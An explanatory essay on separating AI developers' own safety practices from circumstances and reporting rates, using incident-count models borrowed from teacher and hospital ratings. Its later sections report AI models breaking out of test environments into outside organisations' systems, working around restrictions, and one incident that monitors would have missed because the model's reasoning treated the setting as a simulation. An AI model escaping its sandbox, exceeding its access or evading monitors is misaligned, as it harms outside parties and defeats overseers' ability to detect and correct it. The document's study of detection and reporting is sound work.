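# How much of an AI developer's safety record reflects its own practices?

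## What is a safety record, and what does a value-added estimate take out of it?

An AI developer's safety record is the set of incidents recorded for it over a stated period, and their severity. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took an action that its developer or user had not authorized, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or a coding agent deleting a customer's files. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also include events that could have caused harm but did not. Public databases gather incidents largely from news reports, and their totals are rising. The Stanford AI Index counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, as cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026).

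Two AI developers can record the same number of incidents even if one works much more carefully, so a short record isn't proof of careful work. Suppose Developers A and B each recorded 12 incidents last year, but A had twice as many user sessions, its users brought riskier tasks, and its staff found and reported a larger share of what went wrong. A would then deserve much more credit than B.

Real counts have the same defect. Among the ten developers that appear most often in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, OpenAI (14%) and Meta (10%) have the most reported incidents since 2015. TIME magazine found it unsurprising that the major companies lead such lists, given their market dominance. For almost half of the incidents in the MIT tracker, the system's developer is unknown.

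A class may score well because of its teacher or because of its pupils. For decades, economists have tried to separate the two by calculating a value-added estimate, which is the teacher's contribution after adjusting for differences between pupils. Much of this method also applies to AI developers.

### The formula

A courier firm makes a good first case. Count the dents in its vans over a year. The total depends on how many deliveries the vans made, and on the streets, since a medieval town centre dents more vans than a ring road whoever is driving. It depends on how well the firm trains its drivers. It also depends on how many dents the drivers own up to. For an AI developer, the same four influences give

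$$\text{recorded incidents} \sim \text{Poisson}(E \times h \times \theta \times r)$$

- $E$ is the exposure, the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. For the courier these are deliveries; for an AI system they may be sessions, test runs or miles.
- $h$ is the hazard, the incident rate that an average developer would have with the same case mix. Case mix means the particular blend of users, tasks and settings that a developer's systems face. The courier's hazard is the number of dents per delivery that an average firm would collect on those streets.
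- $\theta$ is the developer effect, the factor by which a developer's true incident rate differs from the hazard of its case mix. A courier with a $\theta$ of 0.5 dents its vans half as often as an average firm would on the same streets. Below 1 is safer than average.
- $r$ is the recording share, the fraction of incidents that someone detects and reports.

The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events that are rare compared with the opportunities for them. Its only parameter is the mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of the mean. A developer with a mean of 12 incidents a year will therefore record between 6 and 19 in about 19 years out of 20, even if its practices stay the same. Counts vary more widely if incidents are not independent because of a common shock, a single cause that produces several incidents at once, such as a faulty test environment.

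The number of true incidents is Poisson with mean $E \times h \times \theta$. Each incident then enters the record with probability $r$, so the number of recorded incidents is also Poisson, and its mean is the product inside the brackets, $E \times h \times \theta \times r$. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) calls this two-stage structure the predominant way to model under-reported counts, and *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) applies it to tuberculosis.

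With invented numbers, the two developers might look like this:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, $E$ | 40 million sessions | 20 million sessions |
| Hazard, $h$ | 1.0 per million | 0.8 per million |
| Incidents an average developer would expect | 40 | 16 |
| Developer effect, $\theta$ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| True incidents expected | 20 | 24 |
| Recording share, $r$ | 0.6 | 0.5 |
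| Recorded incidents expected | 12 | 12 |

A halved the number of incidents that an average company would have had in its place, and B had half as many again. Credit for practice concerns $\theta$ alone. Practice here means what a developer does that changes the chance of harm and that another developer could have done differently. A circumstance is a feature of the models, users or settings that affects risk and that nobody credits to the developer's safety work. (Whether the capability of a company's own model is a circumstance is a harder question, for the next section.)

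Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the developer effect, which is the recorded count divided by $E \times h \times r$. For A that is 12 / (40 × 1.0 × 0.6) = 0.5. The three numbers in the divisor have to come from outside the record. A company with a $\theta$ of 0.5 and a recording share of 0.6 produces the same counts, on average, as one with a $\theta$ of 1 and a recording share of 0.3. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) makes the general point that, without observations of the true count, no model can distinguish high reporting of few events from low reporting of many.

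Most of this formula appears in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which argues that raw incident counts mix the true frequency of harm per unit of exposure ($h \times \theta$), the scale of deployment ($E$), and how likely incidents are to reach the public record ($r$). Judging a company also requires splitting the frequency into hazard and developer effect, which the paper does not need to do because it sorts incidents by type of harm and not by company.

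$\theta$ is also relative, so if every developer halved its incident rate tomorrow, $h$ would fall by half and no $\theta$ would change. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built one index of frontier AI incidents and another of usage for 2023 to 2025. Incidents grew almost fourfold and usage about nineteenfold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by roughly 80%. Trout and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the technology is becoming more reliable per unit of use, but they warn that the data cannot yield an absolute incident rate. Even if they are right, the trend describes the whole industry, and a company's incident rate could have fallen while the company did worse than its peers.

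### How schools estimate a teacher's contribution

A class's average score reflects, above all, who is in the class. A value-added model therefore starts by predicting how each pupil would have done with an average teacher, using last year's score and facts about the pupil's background. It then compares the prediction with the actual score. In its simplest form:

$$A_i = \beta X_i + \mu_j + e_i$$

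$A_i$ is the score of pupil $i$, and $X_i$ stands for last year's score and the background facts. $\beta$ is how much those facts usually matter, $\mu_j$ is the contribution of teacher $j$, and $e_i$ is everything else, such as a head cold on the day or a lucky guess. The estimate of $\mu_j$ is the average difference between $A_i$ and $\beta X_i$ across the teacher's pupils. In an invented example, the model predicts 52, 70 and 61 for three pupils who score 57, 71 and 64. The differences are 5, 1 and 3, so the teacher's estimate is +3.

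In the best-known study of the method, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013) date the first such models to the 1970s. Their $X_i$ includes the previous year's mathematics and English scores, age, absences, suspensions and special-education status, plus averages for the class and the school. They predict a teacher's effect in one year from classes taught in other years, so a lucky class doesn't raise the estimate for its own year. They also pull noisy estimates toward the average, a step called shrinkage. In a large American urban district, a teacher one standard deviation better on this measure raised mathematics scores by about 0.14 standard deviations and English scores by about 0.10.

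They estimate $\beta$ by comparing pupils of the same teacher. If better teachers tended to get better-prepared pupils, a comparison across teachers would attribute some of the effect of teaching to the pupils' preparation. The same problem arises with AI developers. If careful companies attract cautious customers, a regression that compares customers across companies will attribute to the customers some of the reduction in incidents that the companies' care produced.

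School districts adopted value-added models because the alternatives were poor. Ranking teachers by raw test scores, for example, penalises those who teach disadvantaged children. Advocates also argued, as Chetty and colleagues report, that selecting teachers on value added could raise achievement substantially. Wasserstein (2014), in *ASA Statement on Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment*, suggested that the models may have spread because people viewed them as more objective than other information. Diane Ravitch, an education writer and critic of the models, wrote in a 2014 blog post, *Breaking News American Statistical Association Issues Caution on Use of VAM*, that the federal government's $5 billion Race to the Top programme had used cash and mandates to push most states into rating teachers by test scores. By then, according to the American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement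 on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014), uses of the models included pay, ranking, hiring, dismissal and tenure.

According to a summary by the teacher-policy group NCTQ, the same statement found that teachers account for between 1 and 14 percent of the variation in pupils' academic growth. So even in the setting that suits the method best, most of the variation comes from factors other than the teacher.

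### What can go wrong in both settings

Sorting bias arises when some teachers, or some developers, systematically get easier or harder cases and the adjustment doesn't account for it. Chetty and colleagues found that students' test scores from the previous year captured most of the sorting that mattered. A developer that sells mostly to firms with their own review staff is like a teacher with an easy class, but there is no equally good measure of how easy its cases are.

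A simpler problem is that one year's results are noisy. In the district that Chetty and colleagues studied, the correlation between an elementary-school teacher's adjusted class averages in mathematics in adjacent years was only 0.43. A ranking of those teachers based on one year's results would have changed a lot the next year.

Value-added models can also produce false effects, which the people being measured cannot have caused. Brookings' *Can a teacher really impact student height?* describes a study that ran ordinary value-added models on pupils' heights. Some commonly used versions produced teacher "effects" on height that were smaller than those on test scores but roughly comparable, a problem that an analyst looking only at test scores would have missed. The effects on height disappeared in models that pooled several years of classes, which suggests that random error caused them.

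### Where teachers and developers differ

The first difficulty in applying value-added estimates to AI developers is that there are few developers to compare. Chetty and colleagues had about 18 million test scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the twelve frontier developers that have published safety frameworks. With thousands of teachers, an analyst can estimate how widely teachers differ and use that to judge any one of them. Twelve developers give only a rough estimate of how widely $\theta$ varies, and one unusual developer can change it.

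The outcomes also differ. Every pupil's test score carries some information about the teacher, whereas nearly every AI session produces no incident. A year of worldwide news coverage yields a few hundred events spread over all developers, many of them unidentified. Counting these events also gives a wrong refund the same weight as a death.

The prediction is credible because pupils arrive with last year's score, which they earned under a different teacher. AI has no obvious counterpart to that score. The closest would be the incident rate that the same customers had on the same tasks with another company's model, which nobody publishes.

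Exposure is harder to measure for AI than for schools, which know how many children they teach. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, notes that self-driving cars have miles, while most other uses of AI have no agreed unit. A hospital could count every output of a model, every decision in which a clinician used one, or every patient visit with an AI system running, and each choice gives a different rate for the same harms. Sessions are also poorly defined, since a two-line question to a chatbot and a ten-hour run by a coding agent may each count as one.

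AI developers differ from teachers most in how much they control. In the model of Chetty and colleagues, principals assign pupils to classrooms and teachers to classes. An AI developer builds its own model, decides how capable a version to release, sets the terms of use and picks many of its customers. It can lower its own hazard by turning away risky business, which might be good practice or might only pass the risk to a competitor. It can also influence the record itself, because it often learns of an incident first and has some choice about what to tell the public, whereas teachers usually can't choose which test papers to hand in.

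The adjustment is still useful, because a raw count has all of these problems and corrects for none of them. But a developer's $\theta$ should have much wider error bars than a teacher's $\mu$.

### Has anyone estimated developer effects?

No published study appears to have estimated developer effects from the incident records of general-purpose AI. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the most similar method, but it studies capability. It used a regression to explain 809 language models' scores on a knowledge and reasoning benchmark by their training compute, release period and developer. This is a value-added model with companies in place of teachers. Compute explained about 32% of the variation and the developer about 14%. Much of the remaining variation was between models from the same company, some of which used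 compute 40 times more efficiently than others.

Other work compares how developers' models behave in tests. *RefusalBench* (2026) estimates how much refusals of biology prompts depend on whether Anthropic made the model, adjusting for the prompt's subfield and tier. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, gave 18 models from six developers multiple-choice scenarios that test for failings such as sycophancy. The ranking of developers was fairly consistent across 14 such measures, but models from the same developer differed from each other about as much as developers did. Meta ranked poorly in large part because of a single small model. A company's $\theta$ could likewise be an average over products with little in common. In public use, different models get different questions, but a researcher can give every model the same ones, so tests like these largely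 avoid the case-mix problem.

Data on self-driving cars come closer to real records. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) models disengagements, the moments when a test driver has to take over, as a Poisson process. Waymo had 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles, Cruise 0.120, Pony AI 0.225 and Zoox 0.593. The event rate in the paper's basic model depends on miles and time, which accounts for $E$ but leaves $h$ and $\theta$ multiplied together. Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, so the streets may explain some of its sevenfold gap with Waymo, but probably not all of it, because Cruise tested in the same city.

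Modellers assume values for effects that nobody has estimated. In the simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), putting 20% of investment into safety multiplies a provider's incident probability by 0.7, and a larger market share raises it. These are sensible guesses about $\theta$ and $E$, but they are not based on incident data.

Graders avoid this problem by assessing companies' practices directly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* does this for the leading companies, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculates that a company adopting all of its peers' current leading practices would score 54%, three times the current median. These grades measure what companies do or promise. We can't tell whether companies with high grades also have a low $\theta$ until someone estimates $\theta$.

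## Which parts of a record count as practice, and which as circumstance?

The developer effect θ compares a company's incident rate with the rate an average developer would have had with the same case mix. Hospital ratings use the same comparison. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) describes the aim of the US Medicare ratings as comparing a hospital's results with what would happen if the same patients received care that matched the national norm.

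A stand-in hospital takes over the patients. It's less clear what a stand-in AI developer takes over. It could be only the users and their tasks, or the model as well, or even the outside firm that builds the company's tests. Suppose a company had 10 incidents last year. With invented numbers, the answers might be:

| What the average developer takes over | Incidents it would have had | θ of the real company |
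|---|---|---|
| Users and tasks | 8 | 1.25 |
| Users, tasks and model | 20 | 0.5 |
| Users, tasks, model and test contractor | 25 | 0.4 |

The company looks 25% worse than average if the stand-in brings its own model, and 60% better if the stand-in has to work with the company's model and contractor. Better statistics can't settle which figure is right, because the two figures measure different things. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes risk adjustment as separating variation related to quality from variation that isn't. Someone has to decide what counts as quality before separating the two.

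### Two kinds of school effect

Schools had this problem decades ago. Raudenbush and Willms (1995), in *The Estimation of School Effects*, write a pupil's result as a sum:

$$Y = \mu + P + C + S + e$$

$Y$ is the pupil's result and $\mu$ is the overall average. $P$ is the effect of the school's practice, such as its leadership and teaching. $C$ is the effect of its context, such as the backgrounds of the other pupils and local unemployment. $S$ is the effect of the pupil's own background, and $e$ is error.

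The whole-school effect, called Type A, is $P + C$. It is the difference between how a child did and how the same child would have done at a typical school. To measure it perfectly, one would send identical children to different schools at random and compare each child's result with the group's average. Parents want to know this effect because they don't mind whether good results come from the staff or from the classmates.

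The practice effect, or Type B, is $P$ alone. The ideal experiment to measure it would take schools in identical contexts, randomly assign them different practices, and then send in the identical children. Officials who hold staff to account need to know this effect. A school in a poor area may have excellent staff and still not be the one a parent would choose.

Raudenbush and Willms wrote about schools, but their distinction also applies to AI. A customer choosing a product wants to know the whole effect. A clinic buying a chatbot, for example, has no reason to care whether incidents are rare because the developer tested it thoroughly or because the model is too limited to do damage. A regulator judging a developer's diligence wants to know the practice effect. In the invented example, customers should expect 25% more incidents than with an average developer's product, while a regulator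 could conclude that the company halves the incident rate of a dangerous model. Both would be right, so anyone who publishes a safety ranking needs to say which effect it measures.

The practice effect is much harder to estimate than the whole effect. Both require good data on the pupils, but for the practice effect an analyst also has to subtract the context, which is again a problem when better teachers get better-prepared pupils. If good teachers cluster in one kind of area, rich or poor, the schools there get too little credit. Raudenbush and Willms give rural Thailand as an example of effective teaching in disadvantaged areas, because the authorities posted well-trained new teachers to the most remote schools.

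The AI developers with the most capable models may also do the most safety work, in which case adjusting for capability would give them too little credit. Raudenbush and Willms conclude that nobody can know how effective a school's practice is without both a theory of what makes practice effective and measurements of that practice. Their own data, on 5,054 pupils at 20 Scottish secondary schools, contained no such measurements, so they had to treat whatever remained after subtracting background and context as practice. θ is the same kind of remainder, so it includes any circumstance that the analyst fails to measure.

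### Where the line is hard to draw

Raudenbush and Willms admit that the boundary between context and practice is blurry. For example, parents' pressure on their children to do well looks like context, but a school can increase it through its homework policy. They also use the statistician Paul Holland's test, which requires a treatment to be something one could change. The answer depends on who is asking, because a head teacher can't change a child's classmates, but a parent can by moving the child to another school. For AI developers, the test becomes whether another company in the same position could have acted differently.

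A low incident rate usually fails this test if the model is too weak to do much harm. A company that tried and failed to build a powerful model didn't get its low rate by being careful, and any other company with the same model would have the same rate. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI risks, gave the limited capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as one reason for expecting no significant sabotage risk. But companies choose how capable a model to build, and one that held back for safety made a choice its rivals could have made too. Another drawback of treating capability as a circumstance is that weak models are compared only with other weak models, so the scores no longer show any general difference in safety between weak and strong ones. Ash and colleagues reject the equivalent adjustment for national hospital ratings because it would compare rural hospitals with each other and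 hide how they do against the national standard. Still, unless there is evidence that the company could have built a stronger model, its low rate is a circumstance.

Holding back a capable model is easier to call practice, since a rival with the same model could have released it. But this restraint doesn't affect θ, because a model without users adds nothing to the exposure $E$ or the incident count. That is defensible, since a safety record covers what happened, and nobody knows how many incidents an unreleased model would have caused. The company may also have held the model back because it was too expensive to run, and called the delay caution afterwards. Credit for restraint therefore needs evidence from outside the record, such as tests of the model's dangerous abilities and what other companies did with comparable models. If the company's own staff use the model, their sessions count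 towards $E$.

A small market share looks like pure circumstance, because fewer users means fewer occasions for harm. Dividing by $E$ removes the difference, but only if incidents rise in proportion to use. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* assumes that they don't. In its simulated market, a provider's chance of having an incident in a given month is

$$p = 0.20 \times (1 - 1.5s) \times (0.3 + 1.5m) \times \sqrt{M}$$

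where $s$ is the share of its investment that goes to safety, $m$ is its market share, and $M$ is the size of the whole market, which starts at 1. Serious incidents in the previous 15 months add up to 10 percentage points, a regulator's sanction cuts the chance by a quarter, and the result always stays between 2% and 50%.

At the start of a run, a provider with 10% of the market that puts 10% of its investment into safety has a 7.65% chance of an incident. A provider with 40% of the market has the same chance if it puts about 38% into safety. Their records would look alike even though the larger provider puts nearly four times as large a share of its investment into safety. Quadrupling market share from 10% to 40% also only doubles the chance of an incident. With equal safety budgets, the larger provider would therefore have half as many incidents per user, and an analyst who divided by users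 would wrongly attribute the difference to safer practices. All these factors are assumptions, and the paper labels the 20% base rate "stipulated".

Market share can also be a result of the safety record. In one run of the simulation, a critical incident reduced the leading provider's market share by 36 percentage points in a single month. Hospitals present a similar problem. Ash and colleagues note that a high volume of operations may improve a hospital's results through practice, but that volume can also result from how the hospital works. They think it is probably safe to use volume from before the period under assessment, and an analyst of AI companies could do the same with market share. A company still deserves credit for a small share if it chose to limit access to a new product while it learned how people misuse it.

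AI developers often inherit infrastructure, such as a parent company's cloud systems or another firm's base model. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 AI incidents, separates the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, whose use of it, under its own authority, led to harm. This distinction identifies each company's role, but not who could have prevented the harm. A safety team that arrived last month can't replace the systems it found, and any other team would have had the same failures. But over five years the company could have replaced nearly all of those systems, so keeping them was a decision. The same flaw can therefore count as circumstance in a one-month record and as practice in a five-year record.

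A company can usually act sooner when the problem lies with an outside test contractor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment, though Defense One (2026) quotes the company as saying that measures on its own side could also have prevented them. The argument for calling a contractor's mistake circumstance is that it could affect any client, but the client picks the contractor and can check its work. *Whose Risks Count?* treats a provider as the deployer in its own pre-release tests, which puts the provider in charge of them. If one contractor works for several developers and all of them have incidents at similar rates, the contractor is the likely cause, but if only one has incidents, that developer's own checks deserve a closer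 look.

Refusing risky customers may be the hardest practice to classify. It is the developer's choice, but it may only move the risk to a competitor, and the usual adjustment for how risky each developer's customers are can remove any credit for it.

### How over-adjustment removes credit

Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, explain that this over-adjustment commonly happens when an analyst controls for a mediator, which is something that the cause produces and that then affects the outcome. Ash and colleagues give the example of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood. Patients who go into shock are more likely to die, and poor care can bring it on. Adjusting a hospital's rating for shock that began after admission would therefore excuse the hospital for deaths it had helped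 to cause.

Over-adjustment can take away credit that an AI developer has earned. A developer that screens its customers ends up with lower-risk ones, who have fewer incidents. If the analyst controls for customer risk, the benefit of screening disappears from the estimate.

Developer A had 40 million sessions, a hazard of 1.0 per million and 20 true incidents, so its θ was 0.5. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A had turned away customers who would have brought another 10 million sessions with a hazard of 6.0 per million. An average developer that accepted everyone would have had 40 + 60 = 100 incidents in 50 million sessions, or 2.0 per million. A's actual rate was 0.5 per million, so its θ measured against everyone who applied is 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25. The original θ of 0.5 adjusts only for the customers A kept, so it leaves out the further halving A achieved by screening.

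The answer also depends on how much screening is normal. If an average developer would have refused half of those risky sessions, it would have had 70 incidents in 45 million sessions, and A's θ would be 0.32.

Whether A's refusals made the public safer depends on where the refused customers went, which these figures don't show. If they all went to Developer B, whose θ is 1.5, they would have 60 × 1.5 = 90 incidents there. If A had accepted them and handled them as carefully as its other customers, they would have had 30. A's screening would then have improved its own record but caused 60 more incidents overall. If no other company would serve those customers, the screening would have prevented 30 incidents. A regulator can credit A with diligence in either case.

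If screening were the only safety work a company did, adjusting for its customer list would bring its θ to exactly 1. But over-adjustment can also make an effect look larger. Smit and colleagues simulated a study of education and breast cancer in which more education raised women's risk by 2 percentage points overall. Adjusting for smoking, which education reduces, raised the estimate to 13 points. Something similar could happen to a careful AI company that attracts hospitals and banks because they trust it. Suppose its care halves the incident rate on any given task, but its reputation brings in tasks that are twice as hazardous. An analyst who adjusts for the tasks gets a θ of 0.5, although the company has as many incidents per session as it would have had without the care. That figure is right for judging the company's diligence but badly misleading for predicting how many incidents it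 will have. As Smit and colleagues point out, whether an adjustment is excessive depends on the effect one is trying to estimate.

Ash and colleagues' rule for hospitals is to adjust for the characteristics patients have on arrival, and never for what happens afterwards. An AI developer could follow this rule by recording all the customers who apply, before screening them, and all the prompts users submit, before filtering them. It would have to keep data on the customers and prompts it refused, and let an outside analyst see that data. The record would still be incomplete, because strict terms of use deter some risky customers from applying.

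### How often does the fault lie with developers?

One can also examine incidents individually and ask who caused each one, instead of comparing rates. People seem quick to name the developer as a cause. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged the developer to be a major cause even though it was far back in the chain of events. Including the developer in the scenario reduced how much they saw the human user as a cause, but not how much they saw the AI as one.

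De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues tried to do this systematically in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026). They started with 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports. They used a language model to pick out 286 that had happened at work, and could match 214 of these to particular job tasks, such as gathering legal research. Since one incident can involve several tasks, this gave 482 cases.

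They also asked 202 workers and 197 AI developers which traits an AI system should have for each task, using 12 pairs of opposites such as imaginative or practical. They then used the language model to assess from the news reports whether the system had shown a trait the workers didn't want, and whether the incident would have happened without it. By this measure, unwanted traits contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84%, and to 378 of the cases. Human reviewers mostly agreed with the model's judgments about traits.

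To assign fault, the researchers counted a case as attributable to developers if the surveyed developers wanted the trait that the workers didn't. This applied to 293 of the 378 cases, or 78%, although the paper reports 73.6%. The share was 79% in human resources and 44% in customer service.

The study's weak point is that the 197 developers didn't build the systems involved. It infers what the makers of each system chose from answers that show what developers tend to want. There is better evidence for some incidents. In one, Amazon's system for managing its Flex delivery drivers decided whom to fire largely from punctuality data, with little human review. An Amazon engineer said that inside the company the programme's benefits were thought to "far outweigh the collateral damage", which suggests that Amazon knew of the harm and accepted it.

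Even an accurate figure of 78% wouldn't reveal any company's θ, because θ is relative to the company's peers. If developers everywhere prefer fast systems to explainable ones, the resulting incidents are part of the hazard $h$, although a regulator could reasonably blame the whole industry for them.

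## Does a clean record mean few incidents, or few that were noticed?

An incident can be attributed to a company's practices or to its circumstances only if somebody noticed and reported it. The share of incidents that are recorded, $r$, can differ enough between companies to reverse their ranking.

Suppose, with new invented numbers, that Developers A and B have the same exposure and case mix. A has 50 incidents in a year and records 80% of them, or 40. B has 100 incidents and records 20%, or 20. B looks twice as safe as A even though it had twice as many incidents.

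A significance test wouldn't reveal the mistake. If both counts are Poisson, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(40 + 20), or about 7.7. The gap of 20 is 2.6 standard deviations, which most analysts would call significant. More years of data would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. With equal exposure and hazard, the ratio of the two records is

$$\frac{\text{recorded}_A}{\text{recorded}_B} = \frac{\theta_A}{\theta_B} \times \frac{r_A}{r_B}$$

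which here is 0.5 × 4 = 2. A's longer record would show that A is less safe only if A's recording share were less than twice B's.

A company's safety record can include only a small share of its incidents because the company keeps quiet about the rest. The company can also miss incidents unintentionally, since finding them takes logs, staff and a reason to look.

### Hospitals that look harder find more

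Surgery can cause blood clots in the veins. Many cause no symptoms and show up only on a scan, so a hospital's clot rate may depend on how often its doctors order one. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure* (2013), using Medicare claims for 954,926 discharges after major operations at 2,786 US hospitals. They divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned for clots, from 32 scans per 1,000 patients in the lowest group to 167 in the highest. After adjustment for the patients' risk, the clot rate rose with each group, from 5.0 to 13.5 per 1,000.

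That pattern could also arise if hospitals with more clots needed more scans. But Bilimoria and colleagues also compared hospitals by a score based on their size, accreditations and quality programmes. Those with the highest scores gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those with the lowest (95.5% against 93.3%), yet recorded more clots (6.4 against 4.8 per 1,000). Better prevention shouldn't cause clots, so more thorough detection is the more likely explanation, although large hospitals may also get sicker patients than the adjustment allows for.

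Critics questioned the result because the clot counts and the risk adjustment both relied on administrative data, according to *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (2014). Studies that scan patients on a fixed schedule are a useful check because they don't depend on a doctor suspecting a clot. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of patients with severe brain injuries, found clots in 5.5% of patients in four studies where doctors investigated only when they saw a clinical reason. The figure was 15.1% in a study that scanned patients once, on day 7, and 20.7% in a study that scanned them twice a week. Each of the higher figures comes from a single group of patients, but both fit the hospital data well.

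According to the same review, routine scanning finds more clots in the deep veins without reducing the number of more dangerous clots in the lungs. Many of the extra clots may therefore have been fairly harmless. If AI incidents are similar, a developer that searches harder will mostly add minor incidents to its record. Comparing only severe incidents will then reduce the bias but not remove it, because severe incidents can go unnoticed too.

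### How Anthropic's count went from zero to four

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own past tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's model Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Each involved unauthorized access to a different organization's systems. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

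Anthropic relied on an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts (the logs of what the model did in each run) and it wanted to disclose quickly. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic identified the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

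Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including logs from model training and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

| Search in 2026 | Transcripts covered | Incidents known afterwards |
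|---|---|---|
| Before 23 July | No dedicated search | 0 |
| 23–24 July | 141,006 | 3 |
| August | A set the first search missed | 4 |
| Reported in September | About 481 million | 4 |

Between 22 and 24 July, the company's record went from no such incidents to three, though its past testing had not become any less safe. The whole change came from $r$. A developer that had run equally faulty tests but never searched them for incidents would still have a clean record.

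The largest search is good evidence that Anthropic didn't have dozens more incidents of this kind, but it can't rule out a few. It found all four known incidents, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find four out of four one time in 16. The four were also similar, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would catch a different kind of incident. For example, the first scan could have missed harm that didn't involve the internet.

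Automated reviewers also miss incidents. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the known incidents, the monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. This kind of test is a promising way to estimate $r$. A developer could plant a few hundred staged incidents of different kinds in its logs and count how many its monitors catch.

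The count also depends on how severe an event has to be to be included. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four milder kinds of behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic considers these much less severe than the four break-ins, but they were unsanctioned, so a broad definition of an incident includes them. Anthropic acknowledges that the total of four also leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August from its own tests of a Claude model.

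OpenAI also later found that its models had affected more outside organizations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

A later search helps only if the company kept adequate logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, roughly 50,000 people who gave feedback on Anthropic's models had access without the usual filters. They generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged messages, so finding misuse later required going back to the raw transcripts.

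Logging can also fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI lost some of its customers' audit logs after a software change in November 2025 and learned of the problem from a customer report in February 2026. It had no alert for a drop in the number of log entries. A similar fault in a safety log would leave fewer incidents on record, which would look like an improvement in safety.

### What public databases count

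People outside the companies mostly rely on public databases. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and experts, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. In October 2025 it had 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to Abraham and colleagues. The MIT tracker, which now covers 1,600 incidents, uses a language model to classify them by cause, type of harm and severity. MIT warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample, and says it has spot-checked the classifications but not yet validated them systematically.

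Press attention has a large effect on which events enter the database. Abraham and colleagues compared the database's self-driving car incidents with the collisions that companies must report to California by law. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database gained at most four such incidents a month, and none in 54% of months, while California received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

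The comparison is rough because the database also covers cars outside California and the state's reports include collisions too minor for the news. Still, using the database to judge whether a month had been good or bad for self-driving cars in California would have worked little better than guessing.

Market size affects a developer's incident count in two ways. MIT found that incidents associated with OpenAI rose dramatically in 2023, after the public launch of ChatGPT. More users raise $E$, but journalists are also more likely to report a failure in a famous product than in an obscure one, which raises $r$. Dividing by the number of users corrects only for the first effect, so large developers will still tend to look worse than they are.

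New products, by contrast, can look too safe because reports arrive late. Self-driving car incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the database, while the median delay was one day for deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) since 2021. Abraham and colleagues correct for this with nowcasting, a method from disease surveillance that uses past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come. For example, if half of all incidents reach a database within two months and it has four incidents from two months ago, the eventual total is probably about eight. Nowcasting can't account for incidents that are never reported.

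Even a complete database would be hard to convert into incident counts by company. The AI Incident Database's *Anthropic* page lists an incident in which the share features of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Qwen, Mistral and Grok allegedly exposed more than 100,000 user conversations in total. A simple count would give each developer one incident, regardless of how many of the conversations came from its product.

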